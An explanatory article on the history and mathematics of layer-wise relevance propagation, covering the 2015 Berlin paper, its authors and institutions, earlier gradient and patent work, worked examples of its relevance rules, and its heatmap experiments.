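# The relevance-propagation school at TU Berlin and Fraunhofer HHI: its founding and growth

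## What is layer-wise relevance propagation, and which Berlin institutions developed it?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It starts from an output score, such as the network's score for "rooster" on one photograph. It then traces that score backwards through the network until every pixel has a share of it, called the pixel's relevance. Researchers usually colour each pixel by its relevance and call the result a heatmap.

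Six researchers published layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in the journal PLOS ONE in July 2015: Sebastian Bach (who now publishes as Sebastian Lapuschkin), Alexander Binder, Grégoire Montavon, Frederick Klauschen, Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek. Their paper, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, presents LRP as a method for both neural networks and bag-of-words image classifiers, an older kind that counts typical local patterns and feeds the counts to a kernel method (a technique that compares a new image with training images). All but Klauschen, who worked at Charité, Berlin's university hospital, listed an address at the Technische Universität (TU) Berlin. Bach and Samek also listed one at Fraunhofer HHI, the Heinrich Hertz Institute, an applied research institute in the city. Binder had a second post in Singapore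 and Müller one in Seoul. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* page also credits the University of Oslo, though nobody on the 2015 paper listed an address there.

### Explaining one prediction

Explainable AI (XAI), the wider field, includes research on why a model gave a particular output and on what the model has learned. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sorts explanations by the information they carry. Some concern learned representations, such as a prototype, an input built to represent the concept a neuron has come to detect. Others describe a model's behaviour over many inputs, such as the distinct strategies it uses to reach its answers. An LRP heatmap explains one output for one input.

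In the example on Fraunhofer HHI's *Wojciech Samek* page, LRP traces a network's classification of a rooster photograph to the bird's red comb and wattle. This finding applies only to that photograph, and the network may rely on other features when the comb is out of frame. A prototype of "rooster" would show what the network responds to in general, but not whether the comb mattered in this case.

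Even for a single prediction, "explain" is ambiguous. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a slight change to a pixel would change the score. LRP is a decomposition method, meaning it divides up the score itself. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, compared the two on a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis gave high values to areas of empty street, because drawing motorbike-like shapes there would have raised the score. LRP marked only scooter-like structures that were in the picture.

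The same difference shows up in a linear model, where the score is the sum of each pixel's value times its weight. Suppose a pixel has weight 3 and value 0. Sensitivity analysis gives it 9, the squared weight, while decomposition gives it 0 because the pixel added nothing to the score. Someone who wants to know how to change a decision may well prefer the first number, but it doesn't measure how much the pixel contributed to that decision.

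Dividing up a classifier's score makes sense only if a score of zero has a defined meaning. Bach and colleagues assume that the score is positive when the classifier detects the object and negative when it doesn't, so zero is the point of greatest uncertainty. Positive relevance then counts as evidence for the object and negative relevance as evidence against it.

### The basic rule, worked through

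A network computes its score in a forward pass. Each neuron takes the outputs (activations) of the neurons below it, multiplies each one by a connection weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. LRP runs the other way. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the score. Any neuron k that already has a relevance R_k then passes it down to its inputs in proportion to what each of them put in. If input neuron i has activation a_i, and the connection from i to k has weight w_ik, then i receives from k the share

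R_i←k = R_k · (a_i·w_ik) / Σ_h (a_h·w_hk)

where the sum runs over all the inputs h of neuron k. A neuron that feeds several neurons above it adds up the shares it gets from them, and the procedure repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The rule needs only activations and weights, with no derivatives, so it also works for neurons whose function has jumps in it.

A network with two inputs is enough to see this happen. Let x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and let there be two hidden neurons of the common ReLU type (rectified linear unit), which output their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

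h1 = x1 + x2 = 3

h2 = 2·x1 − 0.5·x2 = 1

output = h1 + 2·h2 = 5

The output neuron starts with relevance 5. Its sum consists of 3 from h1 and 2 from h2, so h1 receives 5·3/5 = 3 and h2 receives 5·2/5 = 2.

Next, h1 passes its relevance of 3 back to its inputs. x1 contributed 1 to h1's sum and x2 contributed 2, so they receive 1 and 2 respectively. The other neuron has a relevance of 2 and a sum of 1, to which x1 contributed 2 and x2 contributed −1. So x1 receives 2·2/1 = 4 from this neuron, and x2 receives 2·(−1)/1 = −2.

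| | Share from h1 | Share from h2 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| x2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 2 | 5 |

All the relevance ends up on x1. This is right for this network, because the output simplifies to 5·x1 while both hidden neurons are active. However, x2 gets zero relevance even though it raised the output by 2 through h1 and lowered it by 2 through h2, so on a heatmap it would look just like a pixel that the network had ignored.

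The bottom row of the table shows conservation, the requirement that the relevance in each layer add up to the output score. The total is 5 at the output, 3 + 2 in the hidden layer and 5 + 0 at the inputs. The basic rule guarantees this because the fractions of its relevance that a neuron passes to its inputs sum to one.

An explanation can conserve relevance and still not be sensible, however. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that splits relevance by the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. In the little network, that rule would divide h2's relevance of 2 into 4/3 for x1 and 2/3 for x2. The totals for x1 and x2 would be about 2.33 and 2.67, which still add up to 5, but x2 would now look more important than x1. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints, which several different rules can satisfy.

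### When the sum is close to zero

The basic rule divides by the sum of a neuron's input contributions, which can be close to zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has relevance 2 and its inputs contribute 2 and −1.99. The sum is 0.01, so the inputs' shares of the relevance are 400 and −398. These huge shares still add up to 2, as they should, but if the second contribution moves from −1.99 to −1.98, they shrink to 200 and −198. A tiny change in the image could therefore change the heatmap drastically.

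The two-input network doesn't have this problem, because h2's relevance is always twice its activation and shrinks along with the sum. Larger networks usually add a constant, called a bias, to each neuron's sum. A neuron with a bias of 1 stays clearly active even when its inputs almost cancel, and the rule then divides a sizeable relevance by a number close to zero. Bach and colleagues also give a version that includes the bias in the sum, so the bias absorbs some of the relevance, but they warn that this version can produce unbounded values too.

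Their remedy is a stabiliser, a small number ε that they add to the sum when it is positive and subtract when it is negative. This keeps the denominator away from zero. With ε = 0.1, the shares of 400 and −398 become roughly 36.4 and −36.2. But these add up to only 0.18, so the stabiliser has absorbed most of the neuron's relevance and conservation no longer holds. When the sum is large, little relevance is lost (h1 would still pass on about 2.9 of its 3), but a very large ε would absorb nearly all of it.

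The 2015 paper offers another solution, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. In Samek and colleagues' notation, the positive contributions share α times the neuron's relevance and the negative ones share −β times it, with α − β = 1 so that relevance is still conserved. For α = 2 and β = 1, the neuron whose inputs nearly cancel passes on 4 and −2 instead of 400 and −398. Samek and colleagues report that these values give sharp, nice-looking heatmaps, but concede that no single rule suits every model and dataset equally well. Someone has to choose the rule and the values of α and β, so a heatmap depends to some extent on that choice as well as on the network.

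### The chair, the Fraunhofer institute and BIFOLD

Müller's group is a university chair. Research in Bavaria's *How to become a professor* describes a German chair (Lehrstuhl) as an academic unit under a professor of the highest grade, W3, with its own academic and administrative staff. In the department system common in North America and Britain, professors share rooms and equipment, and technical and administrative staff belong to the department. Die Junge Akademie (2018), an academy of younger scholars, has argued that Germany should switch to that system. A chair suits a new line of research because one person can keep a team on it for many years, but it also makes the research depend heavily on that person.

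According to BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller* page, Müller took over the machine learning chair at TU Berlin in 2006. The TU Berlin Machine Learning Group now has more than 50 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, according to its *Research Profile*. Many of them work on topics largely unrelated to heatmaps, such as molecular simulation, probabilistic models and wearable brain sensors.

Samek's group is part of the Fraunhofer Society, a nonprofit founded in 1949 that runs 74 institutes and independent research units across Germany to turn research into something industry can use. Fraunhofer reports more than 30,000 staff and a yearly budget of €3.6 billion, of which €3.2 billion is for contract research. Federal and state governments cover at most a third of the contract research budget with institutional funding, which they provide every year to keep the institutes running. The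 institutes have to win the rest from companies and from public project funding, which supports a specific purpose for a limited time.

Samek founded the machine learning group at Fraunhofer HHI and has led it since 2014, the year he received his doctorate from TU Berlin, according to Applied Machine Learning Days' *Wojciech Samek* page. HHI later set up an artificial intelligence department with Samek as its head. Samek and Lapuschkin lead the department's Explainable AI group, for which Fraunhofer HHI lists 26 other members. Samek has also been a professor at TU Berlin since May 2022.

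The Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD) grew out of a merger of two Berlin research centres in 2019, too late to have developed LRP. However, one of those centres, the Berlin Big Data Center, funded part of Müller's work on the 2015 paper. BIFOLD is one of Germany's six national AI centres and has permanent public funding. TU Berlin hosts it, with Charité as institutional partner, and it has 14 research groups and more than 150 employees. Müller directs it with Volker Markl, whose field is data management, and Samek is a fellow.

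### Who can award a doctorate

HHI can employ doctoral students but can't award doctorates. German state law reserves that right for universities and institutions of equal rank, as Leopoldina's *Doctorate in transition* (2017) explains. A doctoral student at a Fraunhofer institute therefore also needs a place at one of these institutions.

Fraunhofer sets out the arrangement for doctoral students in a code of conduct. The student normally has a fixed-term contract and works in one of the institute's departments, mostly on its research projects, and the thesis topic should fit those projects as closely as possible. An experienced researcher at the institute provides day-to-day supervision. The student and a university professor agree on the direction of the thesis in consultation with the institute, and the professor also reviews the thesis. The university then examines the student under its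 own rules. The doctorate typically takes three to five years.

This gives the professor much influence over what a Fraunhofer student works on, and it connects the institute and the university through their people. Fraunhofer also appoints its institute directors jointly with universities, where they hold chairs. Samek had no professorship at TU Berlin until 2022, so in the early years a doctoral student in the HHI group presumably needed someone like Müller at the university.

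### What would make this a research school

A research school is a group that shares methods and questions, trains its own successors and outlasts its first project. A large group isn't necessarily a school, since 50 researchers in one chair could all be working on unrelated problems. Similarly, two institutions might share staff without sharing methods or questions.

A school's shared methods should be visible in its work. Its members would adopt one another's rules, change them and argue about when they fail, on problems that the 2015 paper didn't cover. Merely citing the paper would be much weaker evidence of a school.

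Ordinary project grants funded the 2015 paper. Bach's salary came from a project called PROSEC, and Samek's from a federal project on brain-computer interfaces. The work continued beyond those grants, and HHI now has a standing group for explainable AI.

Succession is a harder test of whether this is a school. Lapuschkin, first author of the founding paper, now jointly heads the HHI group, which is a promising sign, but he leads it with Samek, at the institute where both already worked in 2015. Stronger evidence would be former students who run their own groups and set their students new questions in the same line of research. If the research still depended on Müller and Samek, "a large and productive laboratory" would be a more accurate description than "school".

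## What work before 2015 led to the method?

Müller worked on neural networks before he turned to kernel methods, and LRP later drew on both. Leopoldina's *Professor Dr Klaus-Robert Müller* lists a physics degree from the University of Karlsruhe and a doctorate in computer science there in 1992. His thesis was on sparsely connected neural networks. He then joined GMD FIRST, the Berlin institute of Germany's national research centre for computer science. After stays in Illinois and Tokyo, he led the institute's Intelligent Data Analysis group from 1995. The centre joined the Fraunhofer Society in 2001, and the institute became Fraunhofer FIRST.

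Müller became a professor at the University of Potsdam in 1999 but continued to lead his group at FIRST until 2008, two years after he moved to the TU Berlin chair. Some of his colleagues were affiliated with both the university and FIRST, as Bach and Samek later were with TU Berlin and HHI.

In 1998 Müller, Yann LeCun and two others published a guide to training neural networks efficiently. Müller co-wrote an introduction to kernel methods in 2001, and from 2004 to 2007 he ran a project on their theory and practice for the German Research Foundation (DFG). In its work with kernel methods, his group had to work out for the first time why a model had made a particular decision.

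### Why kernel methods hide their reasons

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. The support vector machine (SVM), the best-known kernel method, scores a new input x by comparing it with training examples:

f(x) = b + Σ_i α_i·y_i·k(x_i, x)

Here x_i is a training example, y_i is its label (+1 or −1) and k is the kernel. The SVM learns the weights α_i and the constant b, and assigns the input to the class if the score is positive.

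The learned weights apply to training examples, not to features of the input. Inspecting the model shows which training photographs counted most, but not which part of a new photograph made it resemble them.

The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, makes similarity fall exponentially with the squared distance between two inputs. If a training example sits at (0, 0) and a new input at (1, 1), their similarity is e⁻², or about 0.14. Changing the new input's first feature from 1 to 0 raises the similarity by 0.23, but if the second feature is already 0, the same change raises it by 0.63. The first feature therefore has no fixed weight that a user could look up. A linear kernel gives each feature a fixed weight, but it can only separate classes with a flat boundary.

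### Local gradients

The usual remedy was feature selection, which ranks features by how useful they are across the whole training set and so gives the same answer for every input. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues wanted a separate answer for each input. The group included Müller and Motoaki Kawanabe, a researcher at Fraunhofer FIRST and TU Berlin. The group submitted the paper in April 2009 to the Journal of Machine Learning Research, which published it in June 2010.

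Their explanation is a gradient. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the positive class, the explanation for an input x0 is

η(x0) = ∇p(x), evaluated at x = x0

This vector has one entry per feature. A positive entry means a small increase in the feature would raise the probability, and a large entry means the probability is sensitive to that feature.

Because an SVM doesn't output probabilities, Baehrens and colleagues approximate it with a model that does. They label the training points with the SVM, use those labels to estimate the density of each class around any given point, and convert the densities into probabilities. They tune the model so that its labels differ from the SVM's as rarely as possible, then take its gradient as the explanation. The method needs only the labels a classifier assigns, so it works for any classifier, but the quality of the explanation depends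 on how well the model approximates the classifier.

One test used an SVM that classified handwritten digits from the US Postal Service as twos or eights. The copy's labels differed from the SVM's on 2% of the test images. Baehrens and colleagues displayed each gradient as an image, then changed the digit step by step in the gradient's direction. Many twos gained the missing strokes of an eight. Some eights never became twos, probably because they lay deep among the other eights.

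The larger test came from drug discovery, where chemists have to decide how to alter a promising compound. The dataset listed 6,512 compounds and whether each causes mutations in a standard laboratory test. Baehrens and colleagues described each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures, trained a probabilistic kernel classifier on 2,000 compounds and computed gradients for the other 4,512. Ten of the substructures were already known to cause mutations. Nine of these had mostly positive gradients, and the tenth was rare in the data. Five substructures known to counteract such effects had negative gradients.

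Explaining compounds individually revealed an exception among steroids that a single ranking for all compounds would have hidden. Epoxides, a group of substructures that usually makes compounds mutagenic, had gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained them. Toxicologists had described this immunity in 1983, but nobody had given the model this information. The gradients also suggested a similar, weaker exception for another substructure. Baehrens and colleagues hadn't found this second exception in the pharmaceutical literature, and only laboratory work could confirm it, because gradients describe the model rather than the chemistry.

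The method fails where the probability is flat. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with three clusters of points in a horizontal row, the middle one belonging to a different class, so that horizontal position alone determines the class. The probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero and the most typical member of the class gets no explanation. Second derivatives can still show that the horizontal direction matters, but they don't help if the whole region is flat.

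A more basic limit is that the gradients only describe how to change a decision. In the picture for a two, the strongest marks can lie on blank paper where an eight would have a stroke, as with the empty street in the scooter photograph. Baehrens and colleagues did not determine how much each pixel had contributed to the digit's score.

They also overstated how new their question was. They wrote in their abstract that decision trees were the only existing method that could explain single predictions, but their survey of related work includes a 2008 paper by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, who explained individual predictions by leaving features out and measuring how the output changed.

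### Photographs and the THESEUS programme

Meanwhile, Binder, Kawanabe, Samek and Müller were building classifiers for photographs with money from THESEUS, a research programme of the Federal Ministry of Economics and Technology. Fraunhofer HHI lists eight conference and workshop papers on image classification that Samek wrote with Binder and Kawanabe between 2009 and 2011, five of them under the name Wojcikiewicz.

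In 2011 the group entered the photo annotation contest of ImageCLEF, a series of public tests for image search and labelling. Entrants labelled 10,000 photographs with 99 categories, such as "cat", "vehicle" and "boring". In *The joint submission of the TU Berlin and Fraunhofer FIRST (TUBFI)*, Binder, Samek and colleagues (2011) describe a multi-stage bag-of-words image classifier.

The image classifier first samples small patches of a photograph and describes each one numerically as a local feature, for example by the directions in which brightness changes. It then compares each local feature with a fixed vocabulary of typical patterns, called visual words. Each feature adds weight to its eight nearest visual words, and the weight falls by a factor of 2.4 from each word to the next nearest. Adding up the weights for each visual word gives one long list of numbers for the whole photograph.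 The group repeated this with different sampling methods and colour channels, computed a kernel from each list and combined the kernels in an SVM.

The joint entry narrowly came first both among systems that used only the pictures and among those that also used users' tags. Mean average precision measures how well a system ranks the right photographs above the wrong ones. On this measure, the group's best picture-only run scored 38.85 out of 100, against 38.24 for the nearest competitor. With tags, the group scored 44.34 and the runner-up 43.70.

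The best picture-only run led because of a technique that Samek, Binder and Kawanabe had developed. It fed predictions for 12 general concepts, such as "sky" and "animals", into the classifiers for other categories, and the group used it for 42 of the 99 categories. This improved accuracy but added another step between the pixels and the final score. To explain why a photograph was classified as "boring", someone would have to trace the score back through the SVM, the kernels and the visual words to the image patches.

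### The first patent application

Binder, Kawanabe, Müller and Frederick Klauschen of Charité worked out a way to do this on images of tissue that might contain cancer. They filed a European patent application (published as EP2570970A1) on 16 September 2011, three days before the workshop in Amsterdam where Binder and colleagues presented their contest entry. They filed an international application (published as WO2013037983A1) on 14 September 2012. The patent disclosure in the 2015 LRP paper lists only Binder, Klauschen and Müller, since Kawanabe didn't co-write that paper.

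*Method and System for the Automatic Analysis of an Image* (Klauschen, Kawanabe and colleagues, 2015), the US version of the application, describes a classifier that scores a region of tissue between −1 and 1 for the presence of cancer. The score is reliable only if the region is large enough to hold several cells, but then nobody can see which cells produced it. The method therefore computes a score for every pixel and displays the result as a heatmap, with red for evidence of cancer, blue for evidence against it, and green for little evidence either way. A pathologist could use the heatmap to decide where to look, or to check that no suspicious area was missed. The application includes two example heatmaps but no figures on how well they match a pathologist's judgement.

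The calculation runs backwards through the classifier in three steps. The first divides the SVM's score among the visual words, using a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and slopes at a chosen point. Klauschen and colleagues choose a point x0 where the score is zero, so that only the slope terms remain:

f(x) ≈ Σ_d (x_d − x0_d) · ∂f/∂x_d(x0)

Each term of the Taylor expansion is the relevance of one visual word. The inventors contrast this with the gradients of Baehrens and colleagues, who take the slope at the input. Following that slope may not lead towards the boundary between the classes, and may never reach it. The inventors instead compare the input with a case in which the classifier is undecided, and divide the difference in score among the visual words.

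The relevance that a Taylor expansion assigns to each variable depends on its starting point, x0. Take the function f = x1·x2 − 4 and the input (3, 2), which scores 2. The score is zero at (2, 2), and an expansion from there gives all 2 units of relevance to x1. The score is also zero at (3, 4/3), and an expansion from there gives all 2 units to x2. In both cases the relevance adds up to the score. The application requires x0 to be a zero of the function but doesn't specify which one.

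The second step passes relevance from each visual word to the local features that voted for it. The main text of the application simply multiplies the word's relevance by each vote. An appendix gives another rule, under which each local feature receives a share in proportion to its vote. Suppose a visual word has relevance 6 and three local features voted for it:

| Local feature | Vote | Relevance under the main text's rule | Relevance under the appendix's rule |
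|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Second | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 12 | 6 |

Only the appendix's rule conserves relevance. Klauschen and colleagues justify it on the ground that the relevances of all local features should add up to the approximated score. The rule has the same form as LRP's basic rule, with votes in place of activations times weights. The US application derives from the international one, so the appendix presumably dates from September 2012 at the latest. It is unclear whether the appendix was part of the 2011 filing.

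In the third step, each pixel receives the average relevance of the local features that cover it. This step does not conserve total relevance. If a single local feature with relevance 3 covers 100 pixels, and no other feature covers them, each pixel gets 3 and the total is 300. The 2015 paper corrected this by requiring conservation all the way down to the pixels.

TU Berlin and the Fraunhofer Society jointly own the resulting US patent, which Klauschen and colleagues obtained for them in January 2017.

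### Brain signals

Samek wasn't among the inventors. By then he was also working on brain-computer interfaces, the subject of his 2014 doctorate at TU Berlin. These systems record brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and use learning algorithms to turn the recordings into commands for a device. Leopoldina credits Müller's team with cutting their calibration time from hours to less than 20 minutes. In one study, severely paralysed patients could communicate faster this way than with systems that rely on muscles.

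A brain-computer interface can be accurate without relying on brain activity, because blinking and tensing the jaw also produce electrical signals at the scalp, and a classifier may learn to use them. It would then work well for healthy volunteers but fail for patients who can't move those muscles. Users and researchers therefore need to know which signals the classifier uses.

Samek's thesis was about spatial filters, which combine the electrodes' signals in a weighted sum, and how to keep them reliable when those signals change over time. Even in a model this simple, the weights do not necessarily show where the information comes from. If electrode A picks up a brain signal plus a blink, and electrode B picks up only the blink, the filter A − B isolates the brain signal. B then has as large a weight as A, although it records nothing from the brain.

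It is harder to show that the brain research shaped the LRP rule itself. The clearest exchange of methods went from image analysis to brain research. In 2013 Samek, Binder and Müller published a paper applying multiple kernel learning, a technique for combining kernels that the group had used on photographs, to brain-computer interfaces. The brain research probably mattered more as a reason to distrust accurate classifiers.

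### From visual words to neurons

Montavon brought expertise in neural networks. His TU Berlin doctoral thesis, *On Layer-Wise Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (2013), was about what happens between a network's input and its output. In *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks* (2011), he, Mikio Braun and Müller tested how well a kernel method could solve the task from each layer's activations, and found that the representation improved from one layer to the next. This work examined a network one layer at a time but didn't explain single predictions. Müller also led a DFG project on learning concepts in deep neural networks from 2012 to 2017, so the group was studying such networks well before it published LRP.

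The dates suggest that the method began with kernel-based image classifiers and then moved to neural networks. The inventors filed their first application in September 2011, and Bach and colleagues state that it doesn't deal with neural networks, for which they filed a separate application. PLOS ONE received the LRP paper, which covers both kinds of model, on 19 May 2014. The THESEUS grant that paid for the ImageCLEF entry, number 01MQ07018, also paid for part of Binder's and Müller's work on the LRP paper.

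Researchers wanted to explain single decisions before the work on photographs began. Baehrens and colleagues submitted their paper in April 2009, and their main application was chemistry. It is unclear from the dates when, between 2011 and 2014, someone in Berlin first tried to pass relevance back through a neural network.

The step was fairly natural because Bach and colleagues treat every stage of a classifier as a layer, whether it extracts features or computes the final score. A visual word adds up votes from local features, and a neuron adds up contributions from the neurons below it, so the same proportional rule can divide the relevance of either. They also show that relevance can pass through the layers of many kinds of classifier without a Taylor expansion, and so without choosing a zero point.

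Neural networks created a new difficulty because a neuron's inputs can nearly cancel, and LRP needed a stabiliser to handle this. In the 2011 contest entry and the patent application, votes are never negative, so they can't cancel. The proportional rule fails there only when no local feature has voted for a visual word, and the appendix handles this case by spreading that word's relevance evenly.

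## What did the 2015 paper show, and was it the first of its kind?

Layer-wise relevance propagation is about a year older than its usual date of 2015 suggests. PLOS ONE received the manuscript on 19 May 2014, accepted it on 15 May 2015 and published it on 10 July 2015, almost 14 months after receiving it. In the published version, Bach and colleagues cite two papers from December 2014 and mention a patent application from March 2015, so they revised the text during the review. They may also have added rules or experiments, so it is unclear how closely the submitted version resembled the final one.

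Two of the main earlier papers on visualising image networks appeared in November and December 2013. The LRP paper came out a year and a half later, but the Berlin group had submitted it within about six months of them.

The journal marks Bach and Binder as equal contributors. All six authors helped to design the experiments, but the contribution statement credits only four of them with the theory:

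| Author | Affiliations in 2015 | Theory | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Bach | Fraunhofer HHI; TU Berlin | Yes | Digits, bag-of-words classifiers |
| Alexander Binder | TU Berlin; Singapore University of Technology and Design | Yes | Bag-of-words classifiers, ImageNet network |
| Grégoire Montavon | TU Berlin | Yes | Digits |
| Frederick Klauschen | Charité | No | None |
| Klaus-Robert Müller | TU Berlin; Korea University, Seoul | No | None |
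| Wojciech Samek | Fraunhofer HHI; TU Berlin | Yes | None |

### Constraints instead of a formula

Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints that a rule must satisfy. The first is conservation from layer to layer:

f(x) = … = Σ_k R_k = Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_d R_d

Here k runs over the neurons of one layer, i over those of the layer below and d over the pixels. For neural networks they make this stricter by applying it to each neuron. If R_i←k is the relevance that neuron k sends to its input i, then

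R_i = Σ_k R_i←k

R_k = Σ_i R_i←k

A neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the neurons above it, and it must pass on exactly that amount. The basic proportional rule satisfies both conditions, but so do many other rules.

One of these is the misleading rule that ignores the signs of the contributions. For a classifier that adds up one term per input, f(x) = b + Σ_d α_d·φ_d(x_d), where φ_d is any function of a single input, that rule is

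R_d = f(x) · |α_d·φ_d(x_d)| / Σ_h |α_h·φ_h(x_h)|

Under the first rule, every share has the same sign as f(x). The group prefers R_d = b/V + α_d·φ_d(x_d), where V is the number of inputs. If b is zero and two inputs contribute 3 and −1, their shares under this rule are also 3 and −1, whereas the first rule gives them 1.5 and 0.5.

Bach and colleagues want positive relevance to mean evidence for the object, but the equations they call their main constraints don't enforce this. They also mention a possible extra constraint, that an input with a larger positive contribution never gets a smaller share of the relevance, but leave it out of the definition.

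### The Taylor alternative

The paper also extends the first patent application's Taylor expansion from kernel classifiers to neural networks. The expansion starts from a point x0 where the score is zero. Bach and colleagues add the condition that x0 should lie close to the input x, because the approximation gets worse with distance. To find such a point, they suggest searching along the straight line between x and another image whose score has the opposite sign, since a continuous score must cross zero somewhere on that line. If there are several suitable points, one can average the results.

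This causes problems with neural networks. Tiny changes to an image can flip a network's decision, so the nearest zero point may look identical to the original, and a viewer then learns nothing from the difference between the two. Searching along a line towards a photograph of something else also has a problem, because the points in between are blends that don't look like natural photographs. LRP avoids both problems because it doesn't need a second image. The group kept the Taylor expansion for kernels they couldn't split exactly, and suggested it for network layers that don't fit the propagation rules.

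### The two stabilised rules

Let z_ij = x_i·w_ij be the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and let z_j be the sum of these contributions plus the bias b_j. The epsilon rule, which keeps the denominator away from zero, is

R_i←j = R_j · z_ij / (z_j + ε) if z_j ≥ 0

R_i←j = R_j · z_ij / (z_j − ε) if z_j < 0

In the first case, the inputs together receive R_j · (1 − (b_j + ε)/(z_j + ε)). With z_j = 4, bias b_j = 1 and ε = 1, they receive 60% of the neuron's relevance, and the bias and the stabiliser absorb the other 40%.

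The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i←j = R_j · (α · z_ij⁺ / z_j⁺ + β · z_ij⁻ / z_j⁻), where α + β = 1

The signs mark the positive and negative parts, and z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ include the matching part of the bias. Later papers, including *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), use the condition α − β = 1 instead, so their β = 1 corresponds to β = −1 in the 2015 paper.

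The alpha-beta rule needs no ε, but a bias still absorbs some of the relevance, so neither rule, as published, exactly conserves relevance in a network with biases. Bach and colleagues note that one can redistribute the bias's share to the inputs if necessary.

Choosing α = 2 and β = −1 also makes each neuron's negative shares half as large in total as its positive ones, if biases are ignored. This ratio holds whether the neuron's inputs nearly cancelled or hardly conflicted at all. The group considers it reasonable for ReLU neurons, which are active only when the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones.

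### Heatmaps for bag-of-words classifiers

The first experiment used artificial images of polygons and circles. The classifier learned from tiles of 102 by 102 pixels, labelled positive if they contained at least one polygon. Its kernel doesn't split into one term per visual word, so Bach and colleagues applied the Taylor expansion to the top layer and LRP below it. They cut a larger test picture into overlapping tiles, computed a heatmap for each tile and averaged the heatmaps.

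In the heatmap, polygons came out yellow and red, circles light blue and empty areas green. The classifier had never received any information about where the shapes were, so the heatmap showed positions that weren't in the labels. But it was blurry. Some local features covered squares 36 pixels wide, and empty pixels near a shape took on its colour.

The group took its photographs from PASCAL VOC 2009, a public contest in recognising everyday objects. The classifiers for these images used the histogram intersection kernel, which takes the smaller of two images' values for each visual word and adds up the results. Because the kernel is a sum over visual words, LRP can divide the score among them exactly.

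The paper shows heatmaps for buses, people, aeroplanes and cats. For people, faces and hands scored high, but the hair of a woman who had turned away from the camera did not. Blue sky seemed to count as evidence for an aeroplane, as participants in the PASCAL workshops had already suspected. The plane's tail consistently counted as evidence against an aeroplane. The cat classifier responded to fur, but also to wood and plaster with a similar colour and texture. These readings are plausible but rest on a few pictures. The group did not count how often sky mattered or test the effect of removing it.

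### The digit experiments

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, allowed closer checks because people can easily say what distinguishes a 4 from a 9. The first network had two hidden layers of 400 neurons and classified 98.25% of the test digits correctly. When Bach and colleagues looked for evidence that a 2 was a 6, the lower part of the digit received a positive score because the two digits are similar there. The arc at the top received a strongly negative score, and the total was negative.

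They then trained larger networks with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons. To make these networks learn shapes rather than positions, they shifted the training digits by up to four pixels and added noise. They also gave white pixels the value −1 and black pixels 1, so that blank areas could count as evidence. The gap at the top of a 4 counted as evidence for a 4 and against a 9, and the missing strokes on the left of a 3 counted against an 8. The patterns were similar for ReLU neurons and for neurons using the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function. A network trained for only 10,000 steps, with about 97.0% accuracy, gave more diffuse heatmaps than one trained for a million steps, with 99.2%.

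The evidence up to this point was pictures, and the group's only quantitative test of heatmaps was pixel flipping. The test ranks a digit's pixels by relevance, switches them between black and white in that order by multiplying their values by −1, and records how the network's output changes. If the heatmap assigns the highest relevance to the pixels that matter, the output for the correct digit should fall quickly.

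On roughly 1,000 threes and 1,000 fours, flipping the most relevant pixels first made the classifier's output fall sharply, while flipping the pixels with relevance closest to zero lowered it very slowly. The average over all ten digits showed the same pattern. The output also dropped fast when the group flipped only blank pixels with high relevance, and threes turned into eights. Because a correct heatmap may therefore highlight the empty space beside an object, Bach and colleagues refused to grade heatmaps by how well they match the object's outline.

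In a further test, the group computed a heatmap for a wrong digit and flipped the pixels that counted against it. The network recognised the altered threes as eights for part of the flipping. Fours were harder to turn into nines because the flipped pixels formed a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the score for 9 rose only moderately.

The flipping test is good evidence that the heatmaps reflect what the network uses. It doesn't show that LRP is better than other methods, because the group compared flipping pixels chosen using its heatmaps only with flipping pixels at random. Bach and colleagues also concede that digits favour their method slightly, since a network can learn simple shapes well and may recognise them much as people do.

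### A network from the internet

For the last experiment, the group downloaded a trained network that came with Caffe, an open-source software package, and used it without retraining. The network sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large image-recognition contest. An ordinary processor could compute the heatmaps quickly.

The rooster's comb scored high, as did the edges and handle of an espresso cup. The head of a black widow spider scored higher than Bach and colleagues expected, as it did in other pictures of the species. Some of the relevance for a tabby cat fell on the road beneath it, which was similar to the fur in colour and texture. The heatmaps for two photographs of toilet paper had no clear pattern. The network's scores for "toilet paper" were low in both, so the classifier may be at fault rather than LRP.

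The group computed each heatmap with three settings. With ε = 0.01, the heatmap was fine-grained and contained the most negative relevance. Raising ε to 100 made it coarser and mostly positive, and so did using the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = −1. The group argued that a large ε mainly dampens neurons whose inputs nearly cancel, which are also the ones likely to send out much negative relevance. It checked this on a small number of images.

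In a photograph of a table lamp, LRP assigned little relevance to the boldly patterned wallpaper. This was evidence against the objection that LRP might simply mark edges, since the lower layers of such networks detect them. As with the other ImageNet results, the evidence comes from selected pictures, not from a measurement over many images.

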